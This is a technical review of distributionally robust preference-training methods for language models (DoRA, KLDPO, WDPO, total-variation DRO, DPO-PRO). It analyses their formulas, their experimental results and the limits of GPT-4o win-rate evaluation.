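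With equal shares and γ = 1, the capped factor is simply the sum of cᵢ/(2 − cᵢ) over the responses. In terms of the density ratio, each term is w/(2 + w), which is one third of a relative density ratio with α = ⅓. For the half-and-half mixture, the versions compare as follows:

| True w = Q₀/Q₁ | Exact Q₀/P | DoRA's factor, uncapped | DoRA's factor, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.20 | 1.11 | 0.39 |
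| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 10.00 | 1.15 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 100.00 | 1.31 |

The cap brings the factors much closer to the right range, but it also compresses them. The exact ratio is nine times as large for w = 9 as for w = 1/9, while the capped factor is only three times as large.

The four-loss example used factors of 1.2 and 0.2, which are the exact ratios for w = 1.5 and w = 1/9. For the same values of w, DoRA's uncapped formula gives factors of 2.5 and 1.11, and the last example has 58% of the gradient weight. The capped formula gives 0.76 and 0.39, and the last example has 28%. This 28% is a large improvement on the 82% under KL-based DRO, but slightly more than the 25% under average-loss training. The fall to 6% requires more accurate factors than DoRA's formula would give, even with perfect classifiers.

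The overall size of the factors also matters, because doubling every k in DoRA is equivalent to halving the temperature λ. Doubling every importance weight, by contrast, doesn't change which examples count most. If the classifiers can't tell any of the responses apart, all their outputs are 0.5 and every capped factor is n/3, which is 0.67 for pairs and 1.33 for sets of four. With λ = 1, the effective temperature is then 1.5 for pairs and 0.75 for sets of four, so the same setting gives stronger worst-case weighting to sets of four. Dividing every factor by the dataset average would remove this effect, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

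### Inside or outside the exponential?

The paper is inconsistent about where the factor goes. It appears inside the exponential, next to the loss, in the main objective and the algorithm, but outside the exponential in a later table and in the proof that training converges. The code might settle the question, but Zhu and colleagues had not released it when they submitted the paper.

"Outside" could mean that the factor multiplies each exponential, or that one average factor multiplies the whole logarithm. For the four losses, with the invented factors and λ = 1, the choice makes a large difference:

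| Position of the factor | Objective | Weight on the last example |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the loss | λ log E_P[ exp(kℓ/λ) ] | 6% |
| In front of each exponential | λ log E_P[ k exp(ℓ/λ) ] | 42% |
| In front of the logarithm | k̄ λ log E_P[ exp(ℓ/λ) ] | 82% |

Putting k in front of each exponential has the clearest justification. If k were the exact ratio Q₀/P, this objective would equal λ log E_Q₀[exp(ℓ/λ)], which is KL-based DRO centred on the target. The classifier would correct for the known shift, and the KL ball would guard against the remaining error. But a pair with a bad label and a very high loss would still have a lot of influence, because k does not reduce the loss inside the exponential.

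Putting k next to the loss suppresses such pairs better, and it has a reasonable interpretation when λ is large. The objective is then approximately

```
mean of kℓ + (variance of kℓ) / 2λ
```

If k is the exact ratio, the first term is the average loss under the target. The second penalises uneven values of kℓ, so it can be large even if the model performs equally well on every example, because k itself varies. As λ grows, the second term disappears and DoRA becomes ordinary importance weighting. One version of the paper says a larger λ strengthens the focus on the worst case, but in the formula it weakens it.

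The average factor k̄ in front of the logarithm is the same for every example, so it changes the size of the updates but not the relative weights. This version is therefore KL-based DRO with a different step size. The convergence proof uses this form, so it doesn't cover the objective in the algorithm.

The proof also assumes that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, meaning roughly that it has a single bowl shape. If the loss is also smooth enough, gradient descent approaches the global minimum with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. The loss of a large neural network isn't convex, and Zhu and colleagues say the guarantee may be weaker in that case. They expect DoRA to converge much like the method it is added to.

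One step in the proof is also wrong as stated. It is based on the claim that the logarithm of a convex function is convex because the logarithm is monotonic. This fails for f(x) = x, which is convex but has a concave logarithm. However, the logarithm of an average of exponentials of convex losses is convex, so a different argument would repair the step.

### What the classifier learns to recognise

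The classifier's positive label is "chosen response" rather than "written by a person", which avoids one of the problems with classifiers described earlier. In Anthropic's HH dataset, for example, an AI assistant wrote both responses and a person chose between them. Detecting AI-written text can't separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones, so the classifier has to pick up something about what people chose.

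In UltraFeedback, however, the chosen response is the one that GPT-4 scored higher, so a classifier trained on those labels estimates which responses GPT-4 would score highly. If GPT-4 tends to give long answers higher scores, the classifier learns to associate length with the target, and DoRA gives more weight to prompts with long answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that good responses from strong models such as GPT-4 can stand in for the target when human-preferred responses are scarce. That may be reasonable for general quality, but it can't correct a bias that the strong model introduced.

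With pairs, the classifier may also add little new information. If Q₀ is the distribution of chosen responses and Q₁ that of rejected ones, the mixture assumption holds automatically with α = ½, and the classifier estimates the chosen-to-rejected ratio. By the theorem from Pan and colleagues, DPO learns this same ratio from the same labels when it fits the data perfectly. The classifier summarises those labels with a smaller model, BERT. It could still help if BERT learns broad patterns but not individual labelling errors, which a larger model can memorise more easily.

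That benefit depends on BERT not having memorised the labels, which is a risk because BERT is trained on the same responses it later scores. If it fits its training data perfectly, it outputs 1 for every chosen response and 0 for every other. With equal shares and γ = 1, the capped factor is then 1 for every prompt, and DoRA is identical to KL-based DRO. Developers could avoid this by splitting the data in half and scoring each half with a classifier trained on the other.

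### One factor per prompt can't correct a ranking

The calibration factor is always positive, so it makes an update larger or smaller but never reverses it. If a biased reward model ranks the long pizza recipe above the short one, DoRA can reduce how much that ranking counts, but the model being trained still learns to favour the long recipe.

The factor isn't well suited to detecting a wrong order either. If the same classifier scores both responses in a pair, the capped factor depends on their two scores but not on which response the labeller chose:

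| Classifier output for the chosen response | Output for the rejected response | Capped factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The classifier's scores match the label in the second row and strongly contradict it in the third, yet both pairs have a factor of 0.87 because the factor measures how much the two responses resemble chosen responses on average. DoRA can therefore reduce the influence of a prompt whose answers are all poor, as in a response shift. It cannot identify a flipped label on two otherwise normal answers, although the classifier's separate scores contain some evidence of the flip.

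The earlier calculation for a single pair with many labels shows what this means for a biased judge. Let q be the share of labels that favour the short answer, and p the preference that a flexible model learns. With the same factor k on every label for the pair, setting the derivative of DoRA's objective to zero gives

```
p/(1−p) = [ q/(1−q) ]^( λ/(λ+k) )
```

When k = 1, this is the result for KL-based DRO. People preferred the short answer 70% of the time, but the length-biased judge recorded a preference for it only 40% of the time. At λ = 1, the model learns a 42% preference for the short answer if k is 0.2 and 47% if k is 2. No positive value of k raises that preference above 50%.

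Under the same formula, a larger factor k moves the learned preference closer to 50%, so DoRA makes the model least confident on the pairs that most resemble the target. If 90% of labels favour one answer, the model learns a preference of 86% when k is 0.2 but only 68% when k is 2. For a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately, DoRA reduces over-pessimism where k is below 1 and increases it where k is above 1. A real model has to share its capacity between prompts, so a larger factor may help it fit the examples that resemble the target.

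## Did DoRA improve alignment in its experiments?

In most of Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o preferred models trained with DoRA slightly more often than the same models trained without it. Only one of the twelve main comparisons shows a gain well beyond sampling error. The paper reports no human evaluation, so its evidence about human preferences is indirect.

### How the tests worked

The experiments used two base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three datasets: HH, UltraFeedback, and a collection of forum posts with competing summaries. Before preference training, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the dataset's chosen responses. Some tests used the original preference pairs. The main tests added two responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct to the original two for each prompt, to imitate the mixture response shift that DoRA targets.

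A separate reward model for each dataset scored the four responses. These reward models identified the preferred response 74.6% of the time on HH and UltraFeedback and 89.2% on summaries, so the HH and UltraFeedback rankings probably contain many errors.

The team trained models with listwise DPO, RRHF and LIRE, each with and without DoRA. For HH and summaries, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answer with the dataset's chosen response on 400 randomly selected test prompts. The two answers appeared in random order, and GPT-4o could declare a tie.

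The added synthetic responses may not have done any harm for DoRA to correct. Without DoRA, Llama won 72.9% of HH comparisons after ordinary DPO on the original pairs and 81.0% after listwise DPO on four responses. For Mistral, the figures were 74.8% and 75.0%. The listwise runs also used a different loss and trained only a small set of added weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added responses. If DoRA works by correcting for synthetic responses, its benefit should grow when developers add them. For DPO on HH, the benefit rose from 0.6 to 3.0 points on Mistral but fell from 2.5 to 1.5 on Llama. All four gains are small enough that sampling error could explain the pattern.

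A more direct test would vary the share of synthetic responses while keeping everything else the same.

### The main results

Each cell gives the win rate without DoRA, then with it:

| Task and base model | Listwise DPO | RRHF | LIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, Mistral | 75.0% → 78.0% | 76.5% → 79.8% | 72.8% → 84.0% |
| HH, Llama | 81.0% → 82.5% | 43.8% → 44.5% | 82.0% → 84.5% |
| Summaries, Mistral | 53.3% → 55.3% | 70.0% → 72.0% | 82.5% → 81.0% |
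| Summaries, Llama | 54.5% → 59.0% | 70.8% → 74.0% | 82.5% → 83.8% |

With 400 prompts, a win rate of 75% has a standard error of

```
√( 0.75 × 0.25 / 400 ) ≈ 0.022,  or 2.2 percentage points
```

A gain is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is about 3.1 points if the two sets of verdicts are independent. A gain must then exceed about six points to be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level. Using the same prompts for both models would probably lower this threshold somewhat.

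LIRE's 11.2-point gain on HH with Mistral is almost four standard errors. The next largest gain, 4.5 points for listwise DPO on Llama summaries, is only 1.3 standard errors.

The small gains are more convincing together than separately, because eleven of the twelve are positive. They average 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 if the comparisons are independent. Without the large LIRE result, the average is 2.0 points, still about twice its standard error. DoRA therefore probably raises win rates, as judged by GPT-4o, a little on these tasks. These standard errors account only for the choice of test prompts. Retraining with a different random seed can also change the result, and the listwise results have no margins of error for that.

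LIRE's baseline on Mistral also looks low. Without DoRA, its win rate on HH was 72.8% on Mistral, compared with 82.0% on Llama, and it trailed both other methods on Mistral. Some of the 11.2-point gain may therefore come from an unusually poor baseline run. Several more runs of LIRE alone would test this.

The loss rate for listwise DPO on Llama summaries is also odd. With DoRA, it fell from 42.8% to 30.5%, while the win rate rose by only 4.5 points. That leaves 10.5% for ties, but ties made up at most 2.7% in each of the other eleven summarisation results. The 30.5% may be right, but 40.5% would fit the other results much better.

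### Results after training on UltraFeedback

Zhu and colleagues evaluated the UltraFeedback models on two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model also does the judging. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below include its correction for answer length:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, without → with DoRA | Arena-Hard, without → with DoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Listwise DPO | 18.80% → 18.27% | 12.3% → 12.2% |
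| RRHF | 10.52% → 10.65% | 11.0% → 11.2% |
| LIRE | 28.74% → 31.28% | 20.0% → 20.3% |

Only LIRE's AlpacaEval 2 score changed by more than a point. It rose by 2.5 points, which could still be chance, because a score near 30% on the benchmark's 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. LIRE's Arena-Hard score barely changed.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that listwise DPO did worse with DoRA because UltraFeedback's chosen responses come from many models, while DoRA assumes a single target source. This mismatch could make the classifier less useful. But LIRE improved with the same kind of data, and sampling error is enough to explain a drop of half a point. If the explanation is right, DoRA has a serious limitation, because synthetic datasets often draw their best responses from several models.

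### Which part of DoRA helped?

The paper includes an ablation, a test that uses each component of a method separately. On Mistral with four responses per prompt, the win rates were:

| Task and method | Neither | Worst-case training alone | Classifier weights alone | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, listwise DPO | 75.0% | 76.0% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| HH, RRHF | 76.5% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| HH, LIRE | 72.8% | 65.0% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
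| Summaries, listwise DPO | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Summaries, RRHF | 70.0% | 52.8% | 48.3% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, LIRE | 82.5% | 70.0% | 78.3% | 81.0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the combination is generally better than either component. It had the highest win rate of the three in five of the six rows, though sometimes by very little. For LIRE on HH, the weights alone provided 8.0 of the 11.2 points, and worst-case training added the other 3.2, about 1.2 standard errors. The paper's best result is therefore better evidence for weighting the examples than for worst-case training.

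All three modified versions of LIRE did worse on summaries than LIRE alone. DoRA's 1.5-point drop is within sampling error, but the 12.5-point drop from worst-case training is not.

LIRE's loss function may be a poor fit for worst-case training. The loss is minus the average reward of the listed responses, weighted by the model's rescaled probability for each. Subtracting 2 from every reward for a prompt raises its loss by 2 but leaves the loss's gradient unchanged, because the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 1, this increase multiplies the prompt's worst-case weight relative to other prompts by e², or about 7.4. Worst-case training therefore gives more weight to prompts whose responses all have low rewards, even if the model has little left to learn from them. Subtracting each prompt's average reward from its rewards beforehand would prevent this.

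The RRHF results on summaries are harder to explain. Each component alone reduced the win rate by around 20 points, yet the two together raised it by two. The theory gives no reason to expect that combining plain weighting with plain worst-case training would avoid the damage from both. RRHF was sensitive on this task, since Zhu and colleagues found that halving the weight on its fine-tuning term greatly improved the results. Unstable training could therefore have caused the two collapses, in which case we can infer little about the components from them.

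The ablation also suggests that the experiments probably applied the calibration factor to each loss, as in the algorithm. A single average factor in front of the logarithm would change only the size of the updates from worst-case training, and it would be surprising if that took LIRE from 65.0% to 84.0%.

### Changing the temperature

In another test on HH with Mistral, the team varied λ from 0.5 to 4. DoRA's win rate generally fell as λ rose, and worst-case training without the classifier usually did worse than DoRA. This suggests that some emphasis on high-loss examples helps. DoRA showed no sign of becoming over-pessimistic at λ = 0.5, though smaller values might still cause problems.

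The main experiments all used λ = 1. If the team chose this value from the sweep, the HH results on Mistral would be slightly inflated, because the same task would have been used for both tuning and testing.

The sweep also had a result that fits poorly with DoRA's stated aim. At larger values of λ, where the model behaved more like one trained with ordinary average loss, it gave higher probabilities to HH's chosen responses. The models with higher GPT-4o win rates thus tended to fit the target data less closely, giving lower probabilities to the responses people had chosen. This does not make those models worse, since a model can give good answers in different words.

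### Comparisons with other methods

DoRA also improved all four pairwise methods that Zhu and colleagues tried on unmodified preference pairs: DPO and the related losses R-DPO, EXO and SimPO. They think this suggests that even widely used human preference datasets contain noise or distribution shifts. That may be true, but the gains could also come from a change in the effective step size or in how strongly training fits the labels. A comparison against equally carefully tuned baselines would help separate these explanations.

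The DoRA paper tested DPO combined with DoRA against Robust DPO and Dr. DPO on HH pairs, and reports that DoRA had the lowest loss rate. This is true on Llama, where DoRA lost 20.9% of comparisons and Robust DPO lost 22.9%, but on Mistral DoRA lost 21.4% and Robust DPO lost only 20.0%. DoRA won 75.4% of comparisons on both models, while Robust DPO won 74.2% on Llama and 77.8% on Mistral. Given the margins of error, neither method is clearly better, though Robust DPO doesn't work with listwise losses.

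The paper's appendix has a further comparison with statistical rejection sampling optimisation, or RSO. RSO generates many responses and keeps a subset that approximates what the best model would write, so it changes the training data instead of weighting it. The original RSO work generated 64 responses per prompt. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues generated eight and kept four, then trained Mistral on HH prompts:

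| Training loss | RSO wins | RSO losses | DoRA wins | DoRA losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise DPO | 54.0% | 8.5% | 58.5% | 9.5% |
| RRHF | 46.5% | 15.0% | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| LIRE | 56.0% | 13.5% | 57.5% | 11.0% |

The DoRA paper says that RSO consistently does worse than DoRA, but RSO did better on both measures with RRHF and had fewer losses with listwise DPO. If this test also used 400 prompts, all the differences in wins could be due to sampling error. RSO might also improve with its full 64 samples, though that would take much more compute.

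These results don't match the main HH experiment either. LIRE with DoRA won 84.0% there and 57.5% here, where almost a third of the comparisons were ties. The evaluation must have changed in some way that the paper doesn't explain, so the RSO figures can only be usefully compared with each other.

### Why GPT-4o's verdicts are a weak test

The win rates can't measure how closely a model matches the target distribution. Suppose HH's chosen responses are samples from Q₀ and a model reproduces Q₀ exactly. The model's answer and the reference answer would then come from the same distribution, so with their order randomised, any judge would prefer each about equally often. A model that wins 84% and loses 16% writes responses that differ systematically from the chosen ones.

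The difference may be an improvement, as GPT-4o's judgments suggest. HH's chosen responses are only the better of two answers from an early assistant, and many people might prefer a newer model's answer. But the win rate is based on GPT-4o's judgments, so DoRA could raise it by moving the model towards answers GPT-4o rates highly rather than the answers people prefer.

The pizza example shows that an answer can move closer to the chosen response without getting better. After training with LIRE alone, the model gave a recipe with flour, salt, yeast, water and oil. With DoRA, its answer was shorter and closer to the chosen response, which has no yeast. The DoRA recipe also omits yeast but still includes a step to let the dough rise for 30 minutes. Zhu and colleagues present this answer as better aligned because it is concise and resembles the chosen response.

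The listwise DPO answer to the same prompt breaks off mid-sentence, presumably because the team limited dialogue answers to 128 tokens. GPT-4o may mark down unfinished answers. If DoRA makes answers shorter, some of its gain on HH could come from finishing within the limit, and a higher limit would remove this advantage.

The paper offers one other measure of alignment. Zhu and colleagues plotted the reward scores of the trained models' answers against the classifier's probability that each answer came from the target. They found steeper fitted lines with DoRA and interpret this as a stronger correlation. But a slope also depends on how widely the two scores vary, so it can rise while the correlation stays the same. And since DoRA uses the classifier's scores in training, agreement with that classifier is not independent evidence of alignment.

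How well GPT-4o can replace human judges depends on the task. In *SPA* (2025), four students compared answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness. GPT-4o agreed with them on 76% to 91% of the Llama comparisons and up to 94% of the Mistral ones. This is encouraging for DoRA, which uses models of similar size. Agreement can be much lower on more specialised work. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three newer model judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5 Thinking matched the experts 75.3% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 50.0%.

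The effect on a win rate depends on where the disagreements fall. Ignoring ties, let p be the share of prompts on which people prefer the model's answer to the reference. Let s be how often GPT-4o agrees with people on those prompts, and c how often it agrees on the rest. The observed win rate is

```
W = s p + (1 − c)(1 − p)
```

Suppose s is 90% and c is 80%. An observed win rate of 75% then means that people prefer the model's answer 78.6% of the time. If DoRA changes only the style of the answers, so that s rises to 94%, the observed rate rises to 78% although people's preferences have not changed. This 3-point rise is as large as the gain for listwise DPO on HH with Mistral. The 11.2-point LIRE gain is harder to explain this way. Even if s rose to 100%, c would have to fall from 80% to 65% to produce the whole gain. A change that large in the judge's errors is possible but seems unlikely.

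More test prompts would not remove this kind of bias. *DeDPO* (2026) reports a similar systematic bias in an AI annotator for image generators. Win rates can also miss qualities that show up only across many answers. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), training on AI-generated labels gave the highest win rates in a new domain but made the models' answers much less varied.

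### What a stronger evaluation would look like

The most useful test would have people compare answers from the same base model trained with and without DoRA, instead of comparing each with an old reference response. The judges should see complete answers in random order, without knowing which method produced them. Each prompt should have several judges, since people often disagree, and the judges should resemble the users whose preferences define Q₀. The researchers should also train each version several times, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

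Such a study could be fairly small if DoRA's effect were large. About 200 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference at the 5% significance level. A 54–46 preference, which is closer to most of DoRA's reported gains, would require about 1,200. Human evaluation on this scale is feasible. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compared 54 AI judges with human annotators, three experts rated each of 1,994 samples. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also treats human preferences as an important reference for checking automated judges.

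A cheaper option is to have people label only some of the prompts, use those labels to estimate s and c, and solve the formula above for p. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a human-labelled calibration set to correct the judge's bias and calculate confidence intervals. If the judge is accurate enough, the corrected estimate can vary less than an estimate from human labels alone. For DoRA, the researchers would need to estimate the error rates separately for each trained model, because differences in style could change them.

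Searches up to October 2026 found no independent replication or public peer reviews of DoRA. Related experiments have mostly tested other robust methods. Jian and Yang used Dr. DPO, Robust DPO and two others as robust baselines, and *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used KLDPO and the related method WDPO. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) would be a natural comparison because it also handles ranked lists, but it addresses errors in the rankings, while DoRA addresses shifts in the responses.

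## Which other shifts can robust preference training guard against?

DoRA guards against reweighted versions of its training examples. Other methods guard against changes in only the prompts, only the labels or only the mix of user groups, and one covers text that never appeared in the data. A method's value for synthetic data depends on whether its uncertainty set contains people's real preferences and, if so, whether training can use them.

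A set can contain the right preference without the model learning it. In the running example, 70% of people prefer the short pizza answer, but a length-biased judge picks it only 40% of the time. All the sets in this section are closed under mixing, so a set that contains both 40% and 70% also contains 50%. If the model is flexible enough to learn each pair separately, it does best against such a set by treating the pair as a tie, because a tie has a loss of log 2 whatever the labels are, and any other preference could have a higher loss. A smaller set that excludes 50% leaves the model favouring the long answer, so no set of this kind can correct the judge's ranking for such a model.

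### Whole examples: KLDPO and WDPO

Xu and colleagues presented two robust versions of DPO at NeurIPS 2025. KLDPO uses a KL ball, so it can only change how much each observed example counts. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another:

```
W(Q, P) = min over γ  E_γ[ d(z, z′)^p ]
```

Here γ is a plan for moving probability from examples z in P to examples z′ in Q, d is a distance between two examples, and p is usually 1 or 2. With p = 1, moving 10% of the probability a distance of 2 adds 0.2 to the total.

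The KL and Wasserstein balls differ most when the training data lack some type of response. If every pizza answer in the data is long, no KL ball contains a distribution that includes short answers. A Wasserstein ball with a large enough radius does contain it, because probability can move from a long answer to a short one that isn't in the data. The radius needed depends on d, and there is no obvious way to define the distance between two recipes.

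Neither exact problem is practical for a language model, so Xu and colleagues approximate both. KLDPO uses the exponential weights derived earlier, with a fixed temperature, τ. WDPO adds a penalty to the ordinary DPO loss:

```
L_WDPO = average of ℓ(z, θ) + ρ₀ · √( average of ‖∇_z ℓ(z, θ)‖² )
```

The gradient ∇_z measures how fast the loss changes when the example changes slightly. Text is discrete, so the gradient has to use a continuous version, such as the model's token vectors. The penalty comes from a theorem that holds when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, so the penalty protects against small changes to each example. Replacing a long recipe with a three-sentence one is a large change, so in practice WDPO loses much of the Wasserstein ball's theoretical advantage.

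KLDPO used very low temperatures in the experiments on larger models. At τ = 0.005, two examples whose losses differ by 0.05 get weights that differ by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Nearly all the weight then goes to the few examples with the highest losses.

Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters found by either exact method approach the robust optimum at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The proof assumes a simple log-linear model and good data coverage under every distribution in the set. KLDPO's bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss. Whether a better rate is possible is an open question. The theorem bounds only the distance to the robust optimum, which may be far from what people want.

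The experiments tested shifts between objectives. In the simplest one, a GPT-2 model was trained on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated on preferences that gradually shifted towards rewarding anger. DPO did best when the evaluation matched the training preferences and got much worse as the evaluation shifted, while the two robust methods, KLDPO and WDPO, stayed roughly level. In another test, Llama 3.2 1B was trained on pairs of objectives scored by a reward model called ArmoRM. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five evaluation objectives, including three that were not used in training.

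They also trained three Llama models on responses that ArmoRM had ranked and then ran a set of general benchmarks. These benchmarks test abilities and don't contain a controlled preference shift. The gains over DPO look large, but Jian and Yang later trained DPO on the same three models, with the same reward model supplying the labels, and got much better results from it:

| Model and benchmark | DPO, Xu and colleagues | WDPO | KLDPO | DPO, Jian and Yang |
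|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, following instructions (IFEval) | 48% | 52% | 56% | 51.3% |
| 1B, hard mathematics | 8% | 9% | 8% | 8.1% |
| 3B, following instructions | 55% | 62% | 74% | 61.5% |
| 3B, hard mathematics | 8% | 6% | 19% | 21.4% |
| 8B, following instructions | 62% | not run | 75% | 75.4% |
| 8B, hard mathematics | 3% | not run | 22% | 19.5% |

The training setups differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the 8B model scored 3% in mathematics, below the 1B model's 8%, which suggests that DPO training had damaged it. KLDPO may therefore have improved the 8B model by avoiding this damage, which ordinary tuning can also do. KLDPO also lowered the 8B model's score on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, from 44% to 36%.

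Both uncertainty sets can cover a systematic label bias. If every pair had the judge's bias from the example, a KL radius of 0.18 would include the human labels. Shifts in style are harder to cover, since raising the share of short answers from 20% of the data to 60% requires a KL radius of 0.38, and raising it from 2% to 60% requires 1.7. These tests used synthetic training data, with models writing the responses and supplying the labels. However, the shift was from one machine-scored objective to another, so the results don't show whether either method brings a model closer to human preferences.

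### Prompts: total-variation methods

A model might meet questions after release that were rare in its training data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, address this with the total-variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to change places to turn one distribution into another:

```
TV(Q, P) = ½ Σ | Q(z) − P(z) |
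```

The worst case is easy to find within a batch. It moves a share ρ of the weight from the examples with the lowest losses to the example with the highest loss. For losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 3.0, a radius of 0.2 gives weights of 5%, 25%, 25% and 45%. Only the order of the losses matters, so the last example would get the same 45% if its loss were 0.7. If the pair with the highest loss has a bad label, it still gets at least a share ρ of the weight, however large the batch is.

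Mandal and colleagues apply this to reward model training, reinforcement learning and DPO. They describe the aim as robustness to changes in prompts, but the reward model and DPO versions reweight whole examples, including the responses and labels. Only the reinforcement learning version varies just the prompts, because the model writes a new response to each one during training.

That version gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards are low after subtracting the drift penalty. But as with LIRE, a prompt with low rewards may not be the worst case, because Bradley–Terry rewards for different prompts aren't on a common scale.

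The main experiments used Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and a large public preference dataset called Unified-Feedback. Each score below is the percentage of pairs in which the trained model ranked the preferred response higher. A radius of zero is standard training.

| Radius ρ | Reward model on RewardBench | DPO on Unified-Feedback | DPO on HHH Alignment | DPO on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
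| 0 | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The best robust reward model gained 0.6 points on average, about the size of the standard errors. It gained 4.6 points on reasoning but lost 2.5 on difficult chat questions. DPO improved more, by up to 3.3 points on MT-Bench. But its accuracy also rose by 3.6 points on Unified-Feedback, where no shift had occurred. That accuracy was highest at a radius of 1, which trains only on the hardest example in each batch. The gains may therefore come as much from fitting the training data faster as from protection against a shift.

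For reinforcement learning, Mandal and colleagues highlight a ten-point rise in reasoning accuracy at a radius of 0.1. The result comes from a single run, and one of the seven reasoning subsets accounts for the rise. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 38.3% on that subset and fell on the other six.

The reward model and DPO sets contain the example judge's bias at a radius of 0.3, and they contain the change from 20% to 60% short answers at 0.4. At 0.4, the robust reward model had already lost 11 points of accuracy. The reinforcement-learning set can't contain a label bias at any radius, because its definition assumes the reward model is correct. None of these tests compares AI labels with human ones.

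### Labels alone: DPO-PRO

A set over whole examples can spend its radius on prompts or responses that hardly ever occur. As noted earlier, Kim and colleagues consider labels the most persistent source of error, so their method, DPO-PRO, changes nothing else. For each pair it needs an estimate q of the probability that the first answer is better. The worst case can replace q with any probability p that satisfies

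```
(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q)
```

This is a ball in the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. The expected loss is linear in p, so the worst p is at the end of the allowed range that contradicts the model's current preference. Finding it requires no search, and the method adds almost no computation to DPO.

The result is DPO with an extra penalty. Let m be the model's score gap between the two answers, which is positive if it prefers the first. Its loss when the second answer wins exceeds its loss when the first wins by exactly m, because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m. If the model prefers the first answer, the worst case moves √(ρq(1−q)) of the probability to the second. Unless this would take p below 0 or above 1, the loss becomes

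```
L_DPO-PRO = L_DPO + √( ρ q(1 − q) ) · | m |
```

The penalty on large score gaps weakens as the labels become more decisive, so a model can remain confident when the labels are nearly unanimous but not when they are close to even. At ρ = 0.1, the penalty's coefficient is 0.16 when q is 50%, 0.07 when q is 95% and zero when q is 100%.

For a single pair, the loss is lowest at the allowed probability nearest to 50%. For the earlier careless labeller and the biased judge, this gives:

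| Radius ρ | Learned preference from the careless labeller (62%) | Learned preference from the biased judge (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 58% | 44% |
| 0.03 | 54% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |

People's actual preference in both cases was 70%. At ρ = 0.1, the method treats every preference between about 35% and 65% as a tie. The set would need a radius of 0.375 to contain the human preference behind the judge's 40%. That is almost four times the largest radius Kim and colleagues tested.

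DPO-PRO offers no protection when a judge is consistently wrong. With a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, and DPO-PRO reduces to DPO. Developers can estimate q by asking an LLM judge several times, but a judge with a stable length bias will mostly repeat its answer, so q will still be close to 0 or 1. They can also replace labels of 1 and 0 with, say, 0.95 and 0.05, but this makes the model more cautious about every pair equally. The set doesn't include differences in response style, because the responses are fixed.

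Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on Phi-3-mini with UltraFeedback prompts. They took the preferences of a reward model as the truth and flipped each label with a probability of 0%, 30% or 60%. The win rates are against the dataset's chosen responses:

| Method | Reward model as judge: 0%, 30%, 60% flipped | GPT-4o-mini as judge: 0%, 30%, 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8%, 28.2%, 21.8% | 43.8%, 36.2%, 27.0% |
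| Dr. DPO | 29.4%, 29.1%, 21.4% | 44.9%, 38.8%, 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6%, 27.8%, 22.0% | 43.2%, 35.2%, 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2%, 27.0%, 24.1% | 40.3%, 33.5%, 28.0% |

With the reward model as the judge, DPO and Dr. DPO both beat DPO-PRO at 30% noise, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO was best at every noise level. DPO-PRO's clearest advantage came at 60%, where flipping reverses the majority preference. A response preferred 90% of the time is then labeled as preferred only 42% of the time, so a model does better by learning less from the labels. Flipping at this rate resembles a systematic bias more than the random noise in most such tests. The result fits the theory, since DPO-PRO limits the harm from the reversed labels but doesn't recover the right order.

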